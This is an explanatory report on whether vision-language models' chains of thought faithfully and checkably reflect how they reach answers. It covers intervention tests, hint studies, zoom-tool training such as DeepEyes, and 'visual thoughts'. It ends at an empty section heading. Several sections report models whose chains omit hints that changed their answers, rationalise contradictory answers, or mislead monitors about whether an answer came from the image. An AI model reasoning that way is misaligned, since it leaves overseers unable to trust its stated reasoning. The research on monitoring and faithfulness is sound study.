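# Multimodal chain-of-thought reasoning: whether steps in text, images and numbers are faithful and checkable

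## What is a multimodal chain of thought, and when is it faithful?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model produces before it answers. It is multimodal when the question includes an image, such as a photograph, diagram or chart. Vision-language models (VLMs) handle such questions because they take images as well as text. Most of their chains consist of ordinary sentences, though some also contain cropped images, drawings, coordinates, or vectors that people cannot read.

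Developers value chains because working in steps often improves the answers. Many people also assume that a chain explains how the model reached its answer, which is a separate and much stronger claim. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers made a central claim that depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

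A language model works on vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A typical VLM cuts the image into small patches, and a separate network, the image encoder, turns the patches into vectors. A connecting layer converts these to the format the language model uses, and they are added to the input alongside the vectors for the question. The model then writes its chain one token at a time. For each new token, it can use the image vectors, the question, and the chain so far.

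The image stays available after the model has described it, so the model can draw its answer directly from the image, whatever the chain contains. But it doesn't necessarily do so. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tracked attention in Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each earlier vector counts. The image's share was low from the start because the standing instructions before the question drew attention away from it, and that share fell further as the chain went on.

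### Four properties that come apart

Suppose a chart shows a blue bar at 38 and an orange bar at 53, and the question asks for the difference. One VLM writes that the blue bar is at 48 and the orange bar at 63, subtracts, and answers 15. Both readings are wrong, but each is ten too high, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. Another VLM writes the correct values, 38 and 53, subtracts, and also answers 15, but it took that answer from a caption below the chart that gives the difference. The subtraction it wrote down played no part in its answer.

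A chain is *grounded* when its statements about the image are true, as in the chain with 38 and 53 but not the one with 48 and 63. Many papers call this property "visual faithfulness", including *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025), which points out that it applies only to steps that report something seen. "The orange bar is at 53" is one of these visual claims. The property doesn't apply to "53 minus 38 is 15", because no chart could make that false. In chains from ThinkLite-VL, a model trained to reason at length, the paper reports right answers after false visual claims, and also an accurate description followed by a wrong answer.

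A chain is *faithful* when it reflects what determined the answer. The model that copied the caption produced an unfaithful chain. The model that misread the bars may well have produced a faithful one, because if it read the heights as 48 and 63 and then subtracted, its chain accurately records how it reached the answer, including the mistake.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for faithfulness. A step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The answer must causally depend on the reasoning as written. The chain must be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause (here, that would include the caption) but not every internal operation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards, though they relax this requirement because a chain can accurately report a bad argument that the model followed.

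A step is *checkable* when someone other than the model can establish whether it is correct. Anyone can check that 63 minus 48 is 15. Checking that the orange bar stands at 63 requires the chart and, if the bars have no printed values, a careful look at the axis. Every step the caption-copying model wrote would pass such a check, because it tests whether a step is correct, not whether the step influenced the answer.

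A chain is *monitorable* when an outside reader, human or machine, can tell from it what influenced the answer. If the model had written "the caption gives the gap as 15", a reader would have known that the caption influenced its answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than full faithfulness. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that an accurate record of every step is a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. METR prefers to treat the chain as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks with a lot to remember or plan. A scratchpad can be informative even if it leaves out some of the model's reasoning.

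Monitorability also depends on who is reading. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report two text-only studies in which faithfulness and monitorability did not go together. In one, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step was related to the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the chain, the answer and the reference solution, gave the analyses exactly the right grade only 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

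In their other study, the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor that knew the correct answers correctly sorted all 22 test cases into swayed and unswayed, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer, so the chain wasn't needed for the perfect score. In the chart example, a caption that wrongly gave the gap as 25 would produce the same situation, because anyone who knows the true gap can flag an answer of 25 without reading the chain.

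### Changing a step and comparing the answers

Researchers can check grounding by comparing the text with the image. Faithfulness is harder to establish because it concerns causes inside the model, and the chain may not reflect them accurately. To test it, researchers change one part of the chain or the input, hold the rest fixed, and compare the model's new answer with the original.

In the chart example, an experimenter could change "the orange bar is at 53" to "the orange bar is at 58" and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 20, the number in the chain affected the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) concludes from this kind of result only that the model is not ignoring the reasoning. The chain may still leave out other things that affected the answer.

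*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that deleting the chain and planting an error in it test different things. Deletion tests whether the model needs the chain, and a planted error tests whether a wrong chain constrains what comes next. A capable VLM might correctly answer 15 without writing a chain, but still answer 20 when given a chain with a planted error.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, extended the method to chains that mix text with crops of the image. Write $T$ for the text steps, $V$ for the crops and $A$ for the answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. The effect of the crops is then

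$$VE = \mathbb{E}[A \mid do(V), T] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid V, T]$$

where $do(V)$ means that the experimenters swapped in a crop from the wrong part of the picture and left the text alone. A matching formula changes the text and keeps the crops. Liu and colleagues describe this as a diagnostic probe and stop short of calling it strict causal identification. Scoring by accuracy also discards some information. If the swap turns one wrong answer into another, or breaks as many right answers as it repairs, the measured effect is zero although the model's answers moved.

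An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the experimenter changes 53 to 58 and the model still answers 15. It may have taken 15 from the caption, as before. It may have looked at the bar again and corrected the number without saying so. Or another sentence in the chain may already have contained the difference. The unchanged answer shows that the model could reach 15 without this step, but not whether the step contributed to the answer in the original run. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes too much when it adopts the rule that a model whose answer stays the same despite a flawed chain "is unfaithful to its own stated reasoning process".

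Philosophers call this difficulty overdetermination. In a standard example, used by Mueller (2024) in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise points out that, in experiments on a model's internals, changing a part may not change the model's behaviour even if that part plays a causal role.

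Mueller found documented cases of backups among neurons and other internal components, but none yet of truly simultaneous redundancy in large language models. Redundancy looks common in written chains, however. The experiments in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps or overwrote the model's internal representation of them, and in the vast majority of cases this had no meaningful effect. The paper's explanation is that the model recovers the answer from other steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) shows a limit on what removing steps can detect. If a model keeps $k$ independent routes, each sufficient for the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them. A model that reasons along several routes will then look as if its answer doesn't depend on its steps.

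The remedy is to change several things at once. In the chart example, the experimenter can remove the caption, alter the chain, and redraw the orange bar, first separately and then in combination. If the model stops answering 15 only when all three changes are made together, each route was enough by itself. Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. For example, the experimenter could give the model its original chain with the chart blanked out and the caption removed. An answer of 15 would show that the chain is sufficient, but whether it produced the answer in the original run would still be an inference.

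### What text-only studies found

Most of these methods come from work on text-only models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted biases in prompts and checked whether the chains of thought mentioned them. In one version, the correct option had the same letter in every worked example. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains gave reasons for the resulting answer without mentioning the pattern. A LessWrong essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic. In the naive picture, the question produces the chain and the chain produces the answer. If a bias changes the answer but appears in none of the chains, something seems to influence the answer without going through the chain.

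In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chains of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each chain short after every sentence to see when the final answer was already fixed. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, and the tasks ranked in much the same order.

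Two further tests checked whether the chain helped in ways other than through its stated reasoning. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no chain, so the extra computing time did not explain the benefit. Rewording the chain barely reduced accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the phrasing.

The larger model generally depended less on its chain. On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the chain mattered less as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues interpret this as less faithful reasoning in more capable models. It also fits the two-route problem, since a model that can already do a sum can reach the answer without the chain. They caution that each test rules out only one kind of failure, and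 that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare with the chain.

Models trained to reason at length also often fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

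Those two widely quoted figures do not describe reasoning-trained models in general. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate also depends on how the chains are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 chains gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

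Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Their main evidence separates two ways a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with a hint and $c_h$ the chain the model writes for that version. Let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer.

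$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

To measure the direct effect, researchers add the hint but keep the chain the model wrote without it. For the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the chain it produced. In the chart example, where a caption wrongly gives 25, the indirect effect would be how far the chain still pulls the model towards 25 once the caption is deleted. With a hint attributed to a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three of the small models they tested on three question sets, even though the chains never mentioned the hint. Those chains therefore influenced the answers, and it would be wrong to call them mere after-the-fact justification.

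They also sampled many chains per question. For one model, gemma-3-4b-it, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90%. For hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside an option, extra samples barely raised that chance for the small models. This is less reassuring than the indirect effect, because an overseer reads only the chain the model wrote, not a fuller one it might have written. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That reply seems right for someone relying on the chain to learn about the caption, because the chain leaves the caption out whether one calls the omission unfaithful or incomplete.

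Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time.

### What an image adds

A text-only problem usually states its premises. If a question gives a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and asks for the perimeter, a reader can check that 25 plus 144 is 169 and catch a wrong hypotenuse without any other source. The chart question gives no numbers, so they first appear in the text when the model writes them down, and the arithmetic that follows is equally valid whether it writes 38 and 53 or 48 and 63. A checker can't verify a visual claim from the text alone and needs the chart, the data behind it, or another model that can see the chart, though that model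 can also misread a bar.

Correct perception inside the model does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *SPD-Faith Bench* describes cases in which a VLM's attention fell on the right region of the picture, but its written explanation conflicted with what was there.

When the input includes an image, a chain can also mislead readers about whether the answer came from the image or the text. A model could write "Looking at the chart, the gap is 15" even if it took the number from the caption. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* by adding a misleading text hint to maths problems contained entirely in the picture. Reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models often worked the hint into long, fluent chains. A monitor then had to decide whether the image or the text had driven the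 answer. It was not told about the hint, and it often misclassified those chains as visual reasoning.

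## How are multimodal reasoning chains built?

A vision-language model's reasoning chain can contain ordinary sentences, structured text (such as coordinates), crops or marked-up copies of the image, new drawings, or vectors that are never turned into words or pixels. Each step is added to the model's input, so later steps can use it. These kinds of steps also differ in what computes them and how much of them people can inspect afterward.

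### Ordinary text

*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system made of two small models with the same architecture. The first model takes the question, any accompanying text, the answer options and the image, and writes a rationale, the paper's term for the chain. The second takes the same inputs, with the rationale added to the text, and writes the answer.

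They arrived at this design after training a text-only model of about 200 million parameters on ScienceQA, a set of 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions. The model got 81.6% right when it answered directly, but only 69.3% when it wrote a rationale first. Using separate models to write the rationale and the answer raised accuracy to 78.6%, still below direct answering.

Many rationales contained invented details. Without access to the picture for a question about two magnets, the model wrote that two south poles faced each other, when a north pole faced a south pole. Zhang and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in 56% of the 50 wrong answers they examined. Adding a caption of the picture raised accuracy only slightly, to 79.4%, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture contains. Adding vectors from an image encoder raised accuracy to 85.3% and corrected about 61% of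 the invented details.

Today a single VLM usually does both jobs in one pass, but in both designs the image can affect the answer without going through the rationale. Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 wrong answers from their finished system. In 6% of them, the rationale was correct or empty, so they concluded that it may not have influenced the answer.

A reader can compare the full text of the chain with the original image, but the text doesn't record how the model used that image.

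### Scene graphs and coordinates

Structured text puts the same kind of information into a fixed format. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes, and the relations between them. For the bar chart with bars at 38 and 53, it might list a blue bar with height 38, an orange bar with height 53, and the relation "right of" between them. A bounding box gives an object's position as four numbers, $[x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2]$, which are the coordinates of a rectangle's top-left and bottom-right corners. The model writes these entries one token at a time, and they re-enter its input as text, without any new pixels.

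The main advantage is that a program can take the entries one by one and compare them with human annotations, which is awkward to do with free prose. For boxes, the usual score is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Suppose the annotated box and the model's box are both squares with sides of 100 pixels, and the model's box is 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover together, so the score is one third. If there is no annotation, a person can draw the model's box on the image and check whether it is in the right place.

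This only checks the location. A model can put a perfect box around the orange bar and still write that it stands at 63.

Other software may also supply the entries. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey by Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), describes a model that has to find room for a new sofa. It calls an object detector and a distance estimator, which report a gap of 1.5 metres, and it concludes that a sofa needing 2 metres won't fit. If the 1.5 is wrong, the error comes from the estimator, and the VLM's reasoning can look flawless.

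### Crops and marked-up images

A box can also serve as an instruction. Software cuts out the rectangle and returns it, so the model receives new visual input. Researchers often call this "thinking with images". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, describe such a chain as alternating text and crops, with the answer at the end:

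$$(t_1, v_1, t_2, v_2, \dots, t_K, v_K, t_{K+1}, a)$$

Each $t_i$ is a stretch of text, $v_i$ is the crop returned after it, $a$ is the answer, and $K$ is the number of crops. When $K = 0$, the model writes some text and then answers, as in an ordinary text chain.

In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the tool and the training recipe for a model of this kind, built from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before the user's question, DeepEyes receives a written description of a zoom tool, which requires a box and accepts an optional label. The description includes a sample call with the box [10, 20, 100, 200] and the label "the apple on the desk".

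Suppose the user asks whether the apple has a bruise. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning, followed by a call containing the tool's name, the four numbers and the label in a machine-readable format. Ordinary software then reads the numbers and cuts a rectangle 90 pixels wide and 180 pixels tall out of the original image. The image encoder turns the enlarged crop into vectors, and the software appends them to the model's input.

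The apple now covers more of the encoder's patches than it did in the full image, so the encoder may capture details that were lost before. The model continues with the question, the full image, its own text and the crop available. It can answer or zoom again, up to six times per question in training.

DeepEyes learns about its tools from a written description, so Zheng and colleagues could add a rotation tool by describing it, without retraining the model. Accuracy at reading text in randomly rotated images then rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

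A reader can open each crop and see whether it contains the right thing. In one failed case, DeepEyes had to name the colour of an awning. It guessed green and zoomed in to check, but its next crop showed a blue area instead of the awning, and it changed its answer to a wrong one. In another case, it cropped the correct part of a figure but misread the curves, so the error isn't visible in the crop. A reader also can't tell from a crop whether the model used it.

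### How DeepEyes learned to zoom

Zheng and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, without giving it any example chains to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.

The final training set held about 47,000 questions on everyday photographs, scientific charts and reasoning problems. It excluded questions that the original model always or never answered correctly. For the photographs, it included only questions the model could solve with the correct region in view.

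Training ran for 80 rounds. In each one, the model attempted 256 questions sixteen times each, and every attempt $i$ received a score $R_i$:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} F_i + C + B & \text{if the model zoomed and answered correctly} \\ F_i + C & \text{if it answered correctly without zooming} \\ F_i & \text{if its answer was wrong} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is the reward for a correct answer, and $B$ is a bonus added if an attempt with a correct answer used the zoom tool at least once. $F_i$ is lower for attempts that break the required layout.

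The update method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. In its standard form, the comparison is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer earns 1, the zoom bonus is 0.5, and all sixteen attempts follow the layout. Four attempts zoom and answer correctly, four answer correctly without zooming, and eight are wrong. The mean score is 0.625. $A$ is about 1.35 for the correct attempts that zoomed, 0.58 for the correct ones that didn't, and −0.96 for the wrong ones.

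Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive $A$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A$ less likely. If all sixteen attempts earn the same score, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, which is one reason to remove questions the model always or never solves.

The update skips the tokens of the crops, because the model didn't write them, but includes the box coordinates. DeepEyes therefore learned where to zoom only from how its attempts scored, without anyone marking its boxes as right or wrong.

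The score doesn't depend on whether the crop contained the right object or whether the next sentence described it correctly. An attempt that zooms in on an empty patch of desk and then answers correctly from the full image gets the same score as one that zooms in on the apple and finds the bruise.

The bonus kept the model zooming, and without it the model soon stopped. With a bonus for every zoom, whether or not the answer was correct, the model kept zooming at a low, constant rate. These two versions both scored 87.4% on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, compared with 90.1% when the bonus required a correct answer.

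It is less clear how much the crops themselves helped. Zheng and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same questions with text-only chains. This comparison includes the HR-Bench tests, which use very large images in 4K and 8K versions.

| Accuracy (%) | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Trained with text-only chains | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
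| Trained with crops (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Zheng and colleagues write that training with crops did better on all the benchmarks, but in their own figures text-only training is slightly ahead on the 4K images. On V*, training with crops gained 18.9 points and text-only training gained 17.3. The large difference is on the 8K images, where text-only training lowered accuracy. Zooming should matter most there, because a small object takes up the smallest share of the picture.

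Zheng and colleagues describe three phases of training. The model first zoomed often but in poor places, then often and more accurately, and finally less often but still accurately. They interpret the last phase as zooming only when necessary. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training but found that the trained model often ignored what its crops contained.

### Zooming in ChatGPT and Gemini

This kind of chain reached ChatGPT a month before the DeepEyes paper. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced that the reasoning-trained models o3 and o4-mini could crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture as part of their chains. According to OpenAI, they did this without separate specialised models.

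OpenAI reported 95.7% on V* for its new approach. Zheng and colleagues list GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, at 66.0%. The difference can't be attributed to zooming alone, because o3 was also trained to reason at much greater length. OpenAI said the models sometimes made unnecessary tool calls, could misread an image even after the right calls, and could reason differently on repeated attempts at the same problem, sometimes with wrong results. Zheng and colleagues called o3 a milestone but noted that its inner mechanism was undisclosed.

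An example from OpenAI shows what a ChatGPT user could see of this process. The user uploads a photograph of a notebook and asks what is written on it. The display alternates between the label "Analyzed image", pictures, and short passages in which the model notes that the writing is upside down and plans to rotate the image. Two of the passages each start over from the user's request, so they look more like separate summaries than excerpts from one continuous chain. A reader would need the chain itself to check its contents.

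Both models have since left ChatGPT. OpenAI has published less about images in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as input and text as output. That list covers what customers send and receive, so the model could still use cropped images while it reasons.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not disclose whether the model's reasoning chain includes images. It reports a score of 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on high-resolution computer screens, so Astra can evidently do some precise visual work without a separate zoom tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "long internal chain of thought", but its vision section covers whether the model responds safely to harmful requests that include images.

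*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) explains that the model writes Python code to crop, rotate or annotate an image. The code runs, and the altered image is added to the model's input before it answers. Doshi, a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports a gain of 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. At launch in January 2026, the model could zoom without being prompted, but it needed an explicit prompt to rotate an image or do calculations from one.

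In one of Doshi's examples, Gemini counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a box and a number on each one. Doshi's claim that this ensures an answer with "pixel-perfect understanding" is too strong, because the model decides where the boxes go and can still miss a finger. But anyone who looks at the drawing can catch the mistake, because the missed finger has no number.

Developers who use Gemini through Google's programming interface get a fairly detailed record. Google's *Code execution* documentation shows how to retrieve the model's text, its code, the code's results and any images as separate items. Developers can then rerun the code to check that it produces the same crop. The documentation names Gemini 3 Flash as the officially supported model for this use of images. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, but the description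 of Gemini 3 Flash doesn't establish how they reason with images.

Doshi's other examples include reading a dense table, calculating with its values, and plotting the results. He calls this "verifiable execution". The calculation can be verified, but running the code doesn't check whether the model read the values correctly from the image of the table.

### Drawings made during reasoning

When Gemini plots those results, the plot is a generated image, which may look nothing like the one the user supplied. A model that can only write text can draw this way if other software runs its code.

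In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) have GPT-4o draw a picture as a reasoning step, without additional training. They prompt it to write drawing code in Python and to consider the picture before answering. A Python interpreter runs the code, and the model then receives the picture together with the question. One question asks which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching it on the right and going down. GPT-4o answered "b" when it reasoned in words. The code it wrote draws a circle with a line running down from its right edge, which makes a "q".

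Menon and colleagues tested the method on ASCII art, pictures made of keyboard characters. The model receives the characters as text, although their meaning depends on how they are arranged.

| Accuracy (%) | Reasoning in words | With a drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 21.6 | 66.0 |
| Words | 27.2 | 66.4 |
| Kanji (Japanese characters) | 1.1 | 73.8 |

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the style of lettering. In the "3D" style, where the word is visible only in the arrangement of characters, drawing the text raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. In "Bubble", the letters of the word appear in the text with extra characters around them, and GPT-4o got every one of these right without a drawing but only 42.1% with one. Accuracy also depended on how the model drew the text. When Menon and colleagues simply turned the original characters into an image, accuracy on words was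 22.0%.

For each answer, a reader can inspect the code and the picture it produced. Menon and colleagues used this record to sort the errors on digits into three groups: code that produced no picture, pictures that a person would also find hard to read, and clear pictures that the model misread, which were the most common. GPT-4o also recognised only 80.8% of the original handwritten digits used to make the ASCII versions, so better drawings alone would not have eliminated the errors.

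Some models can produce pictures directly, without code. In Su and colleagues' sofa example, the model generates a picture of the room with the new sofa in place, takes that picture as input, and may detect that the furniture now blocks a path.

They argue that a physically impossible plan will lead to a visibly nonsensical picture, but an image generator could draw the sofa a little too short, so that it appears to fit the gap. The picture would look sensible, and nothing in it would show the change. If the model had drawn a floor plan with code, a reader could look up the length it gave the sofa. Su and colleagues call such code a verifiable record of the model's thought process. The code does record how the picture was made, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

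### Latent visual tokens

Sentences, boxes, crops and drawings all leave something that a person can read or look at. A latent visual token does not. When a language model writes text, it converts its current internal vector $h_t$ into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, $w_t$, and the vector for that token becomes the next input:

$$w_t \sim \text{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = E(w_t)$$

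Here $W$ converts the internal vector into scores for the tokens, and $E$ looks up a token's vector. For a latent visual token, the model skips the choice of a token and feeds its internal vector back, sometimes after a conversion $g$:

$$x_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Vectors are attractive as reasoning steps because a vector can hold much more information than a word. A choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, since $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$. An internal vector has thousands of components and could in principle preserve shapes or positions that would take many words to describe. Whether it does depends on training, which often makes these vectors more similar to the image encoder's vectors for a useful picture or region.

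Researchers with access to the model can count the latent tokens, record their values, and change them to see whether the answer changes, but they can't read them like a sentence. Someone who receives only the model's text may not even know that the model used latent tokens.

The table compares the five forms, assuming the developer releases the whole chain, including any code and images. A user who gets only a summary sees less.

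| Form | How the step re-enters the model | What a reader can inspect | What happens out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | As text tokens | Every sentence, against the original image | How the model read the image, and whether the answer depended on the sentences |
| Scene graphs and coordinates | As text tokens in a fixed format | Each object, relation or box, often with a program | How the model found the entries, and whether it used them |
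| Crops and marked-up images | As image vectors, after a tool alters the original picture | The tool call and the returned image | How the model read the returned image, and whether it affected the answer |
| Generated images | As image vectors, after code or an image generator makes a new picture | The picture, and the code if there is any | How an image generator composed the picture, and how the model then used it |
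| Latent visual tokens | Directly as vectors | The number of tokens and their numerical values | What the vectors represent, and what they contribute to the answer |

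## Does the chain carry the visual information the answer needs?

Although a VLM can answer directly from the image, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Thoughts* that most of the visual information it uses comes through the chain. They say chains improve answers because some steps, which they call visual thoughts, store the visual information the question requires, and later steps use it without going back to the image.

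### Visual steps as a cache

Cheng and colleagues compare a visual thought to a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds data a program will soon need again. The image corresponds to the slower storage that the cache copies from. In the two-bar chart, "the blue bar is at 38 and the orange bar at 53" would be the cached entry, and the subtraction would use those numbers.

They tested four kinds of visual thought: descriptions of the image written with the question in mind, scene graphs, edited images and generated images. The model wrote the descriptions and scene graphs itself. For edited images, it chose a series of operations that separate vision programs carried out, such as detecting and marking objects. For generated images, it wrote a prompt for the image generator DALL-E 3. The model then reasoned towards an answer with the result added to its input. The table gives average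 accuracy over nine sets of questions.

| Average accuracy (%) | No visual thought | Description | Scene graph | Edited image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

Every kind of visual thought raised every model's average, but the models are old, dating from 2023 and 2024. Accuracy also fell in some individual results. On V* questions about attributes such as colour, generated images lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 68.7% to 51.3%. DALL-E 3 made these images from a written prompt, so any detail missing from the prompt could appear in the new picture only by luck.

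For the "no visual thought" column, the prompt told the model to think step by step but to avoid visual descriptions. The gains over that column therefore don't show how much a visual thought would add to a chain the model writes by itself. The edited images also include information from outside object detectors, which may account for part of GPT-4o's seven-point gain.

Cheng and colleagues also had people rate 100 examples. Accuracy rose with how clearly a visual thought expressed what the question was about (a correlation above 0.8), but was not significantly related to its fidelity to the image (a correlation below 0.15). This doesn't show that false descriptions are harmless, because the fidelity scale partly measured completeness. It gave a middle score for capturing the main content accurately and the top score for also being comprehensive. An incomplete description can still be enough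 to answer a question, such as one about two bars in a chart.

### Removing the pictures

For their removal test, Cheng and colleagues used worked solutions that mix text with pictures. They kept the pictures, replaced them with GPT-4o's descriptions, or replaced them with an empty placeholder. The models did best with the pictures and worst with the placeholders, even worse than when they reasoned from the query alone.

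This shows that a chain with missing information can be worse than no chain. It is weaker evidence about chains that models write themselves, because the solutions came from the benchmarks or templates. Text written to accompany a picture may also make little sense without it.

Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a similar test in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*. They gave a model the first few steps of a correct solution and let it finish. On object-counting problems, accuracy after three steps was 64% with the pictures and 56% without them. After seven steps, it was 60% with the pictures and 66% without. The text was identical in both conditions, so by seven steps it probably contained most of what the model needed. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to additional pictures increasingly interfering with the reasoning in text.

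### Does the answer pass through the stored information?

Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B used visual thoughts as a cache by measuring attention from the last token on one sampled science question. Without a visual thought, attention to the image fell almost to zero after the 12th layer. When a visual thought was included, attention to it remained substantial in the deeper layers.

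Attention doesn't establish that the information affected the answer, so they also calculated a saliency score for each layer $l$:

$$I_l = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

$A_{h,l}$ contains the attention weights of one attention head, $h$, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. A large score means the loss is sensitive to that connection, by a first-order estimate. Connections to the later reasoning had much higher scores when they came from the visual thought than when they came from the image.

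In the most informative experiment, Cheng and colleagues blocked connections inside LLaVA while it answered one question. Without a visual thought, the model had chosen the wrong option, A, and with one it had chosen the right option, C. When they blocked the connection between the question and the visual thought in the layers before the 19th, the model no longer chose C. Blocking the connection from the image made no difference.

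That is good evidence that the visual thought determined the answer to that question and that the model did not fall back on the image. But it is one example from one small model. The attention and saliency results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, so the analysis shows only that answers can depend on the chain, not that they usually do.

The model can also still use the image directly when it gives its final answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) addresses the possibility that the written chain points to one answer while the image supports another. It proposes a method that leaves the chain unchanged but shifts the model's attention from answer-related text to selected parts of the image as the model gives its final answer.

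### Giving the chain to a reader without the image

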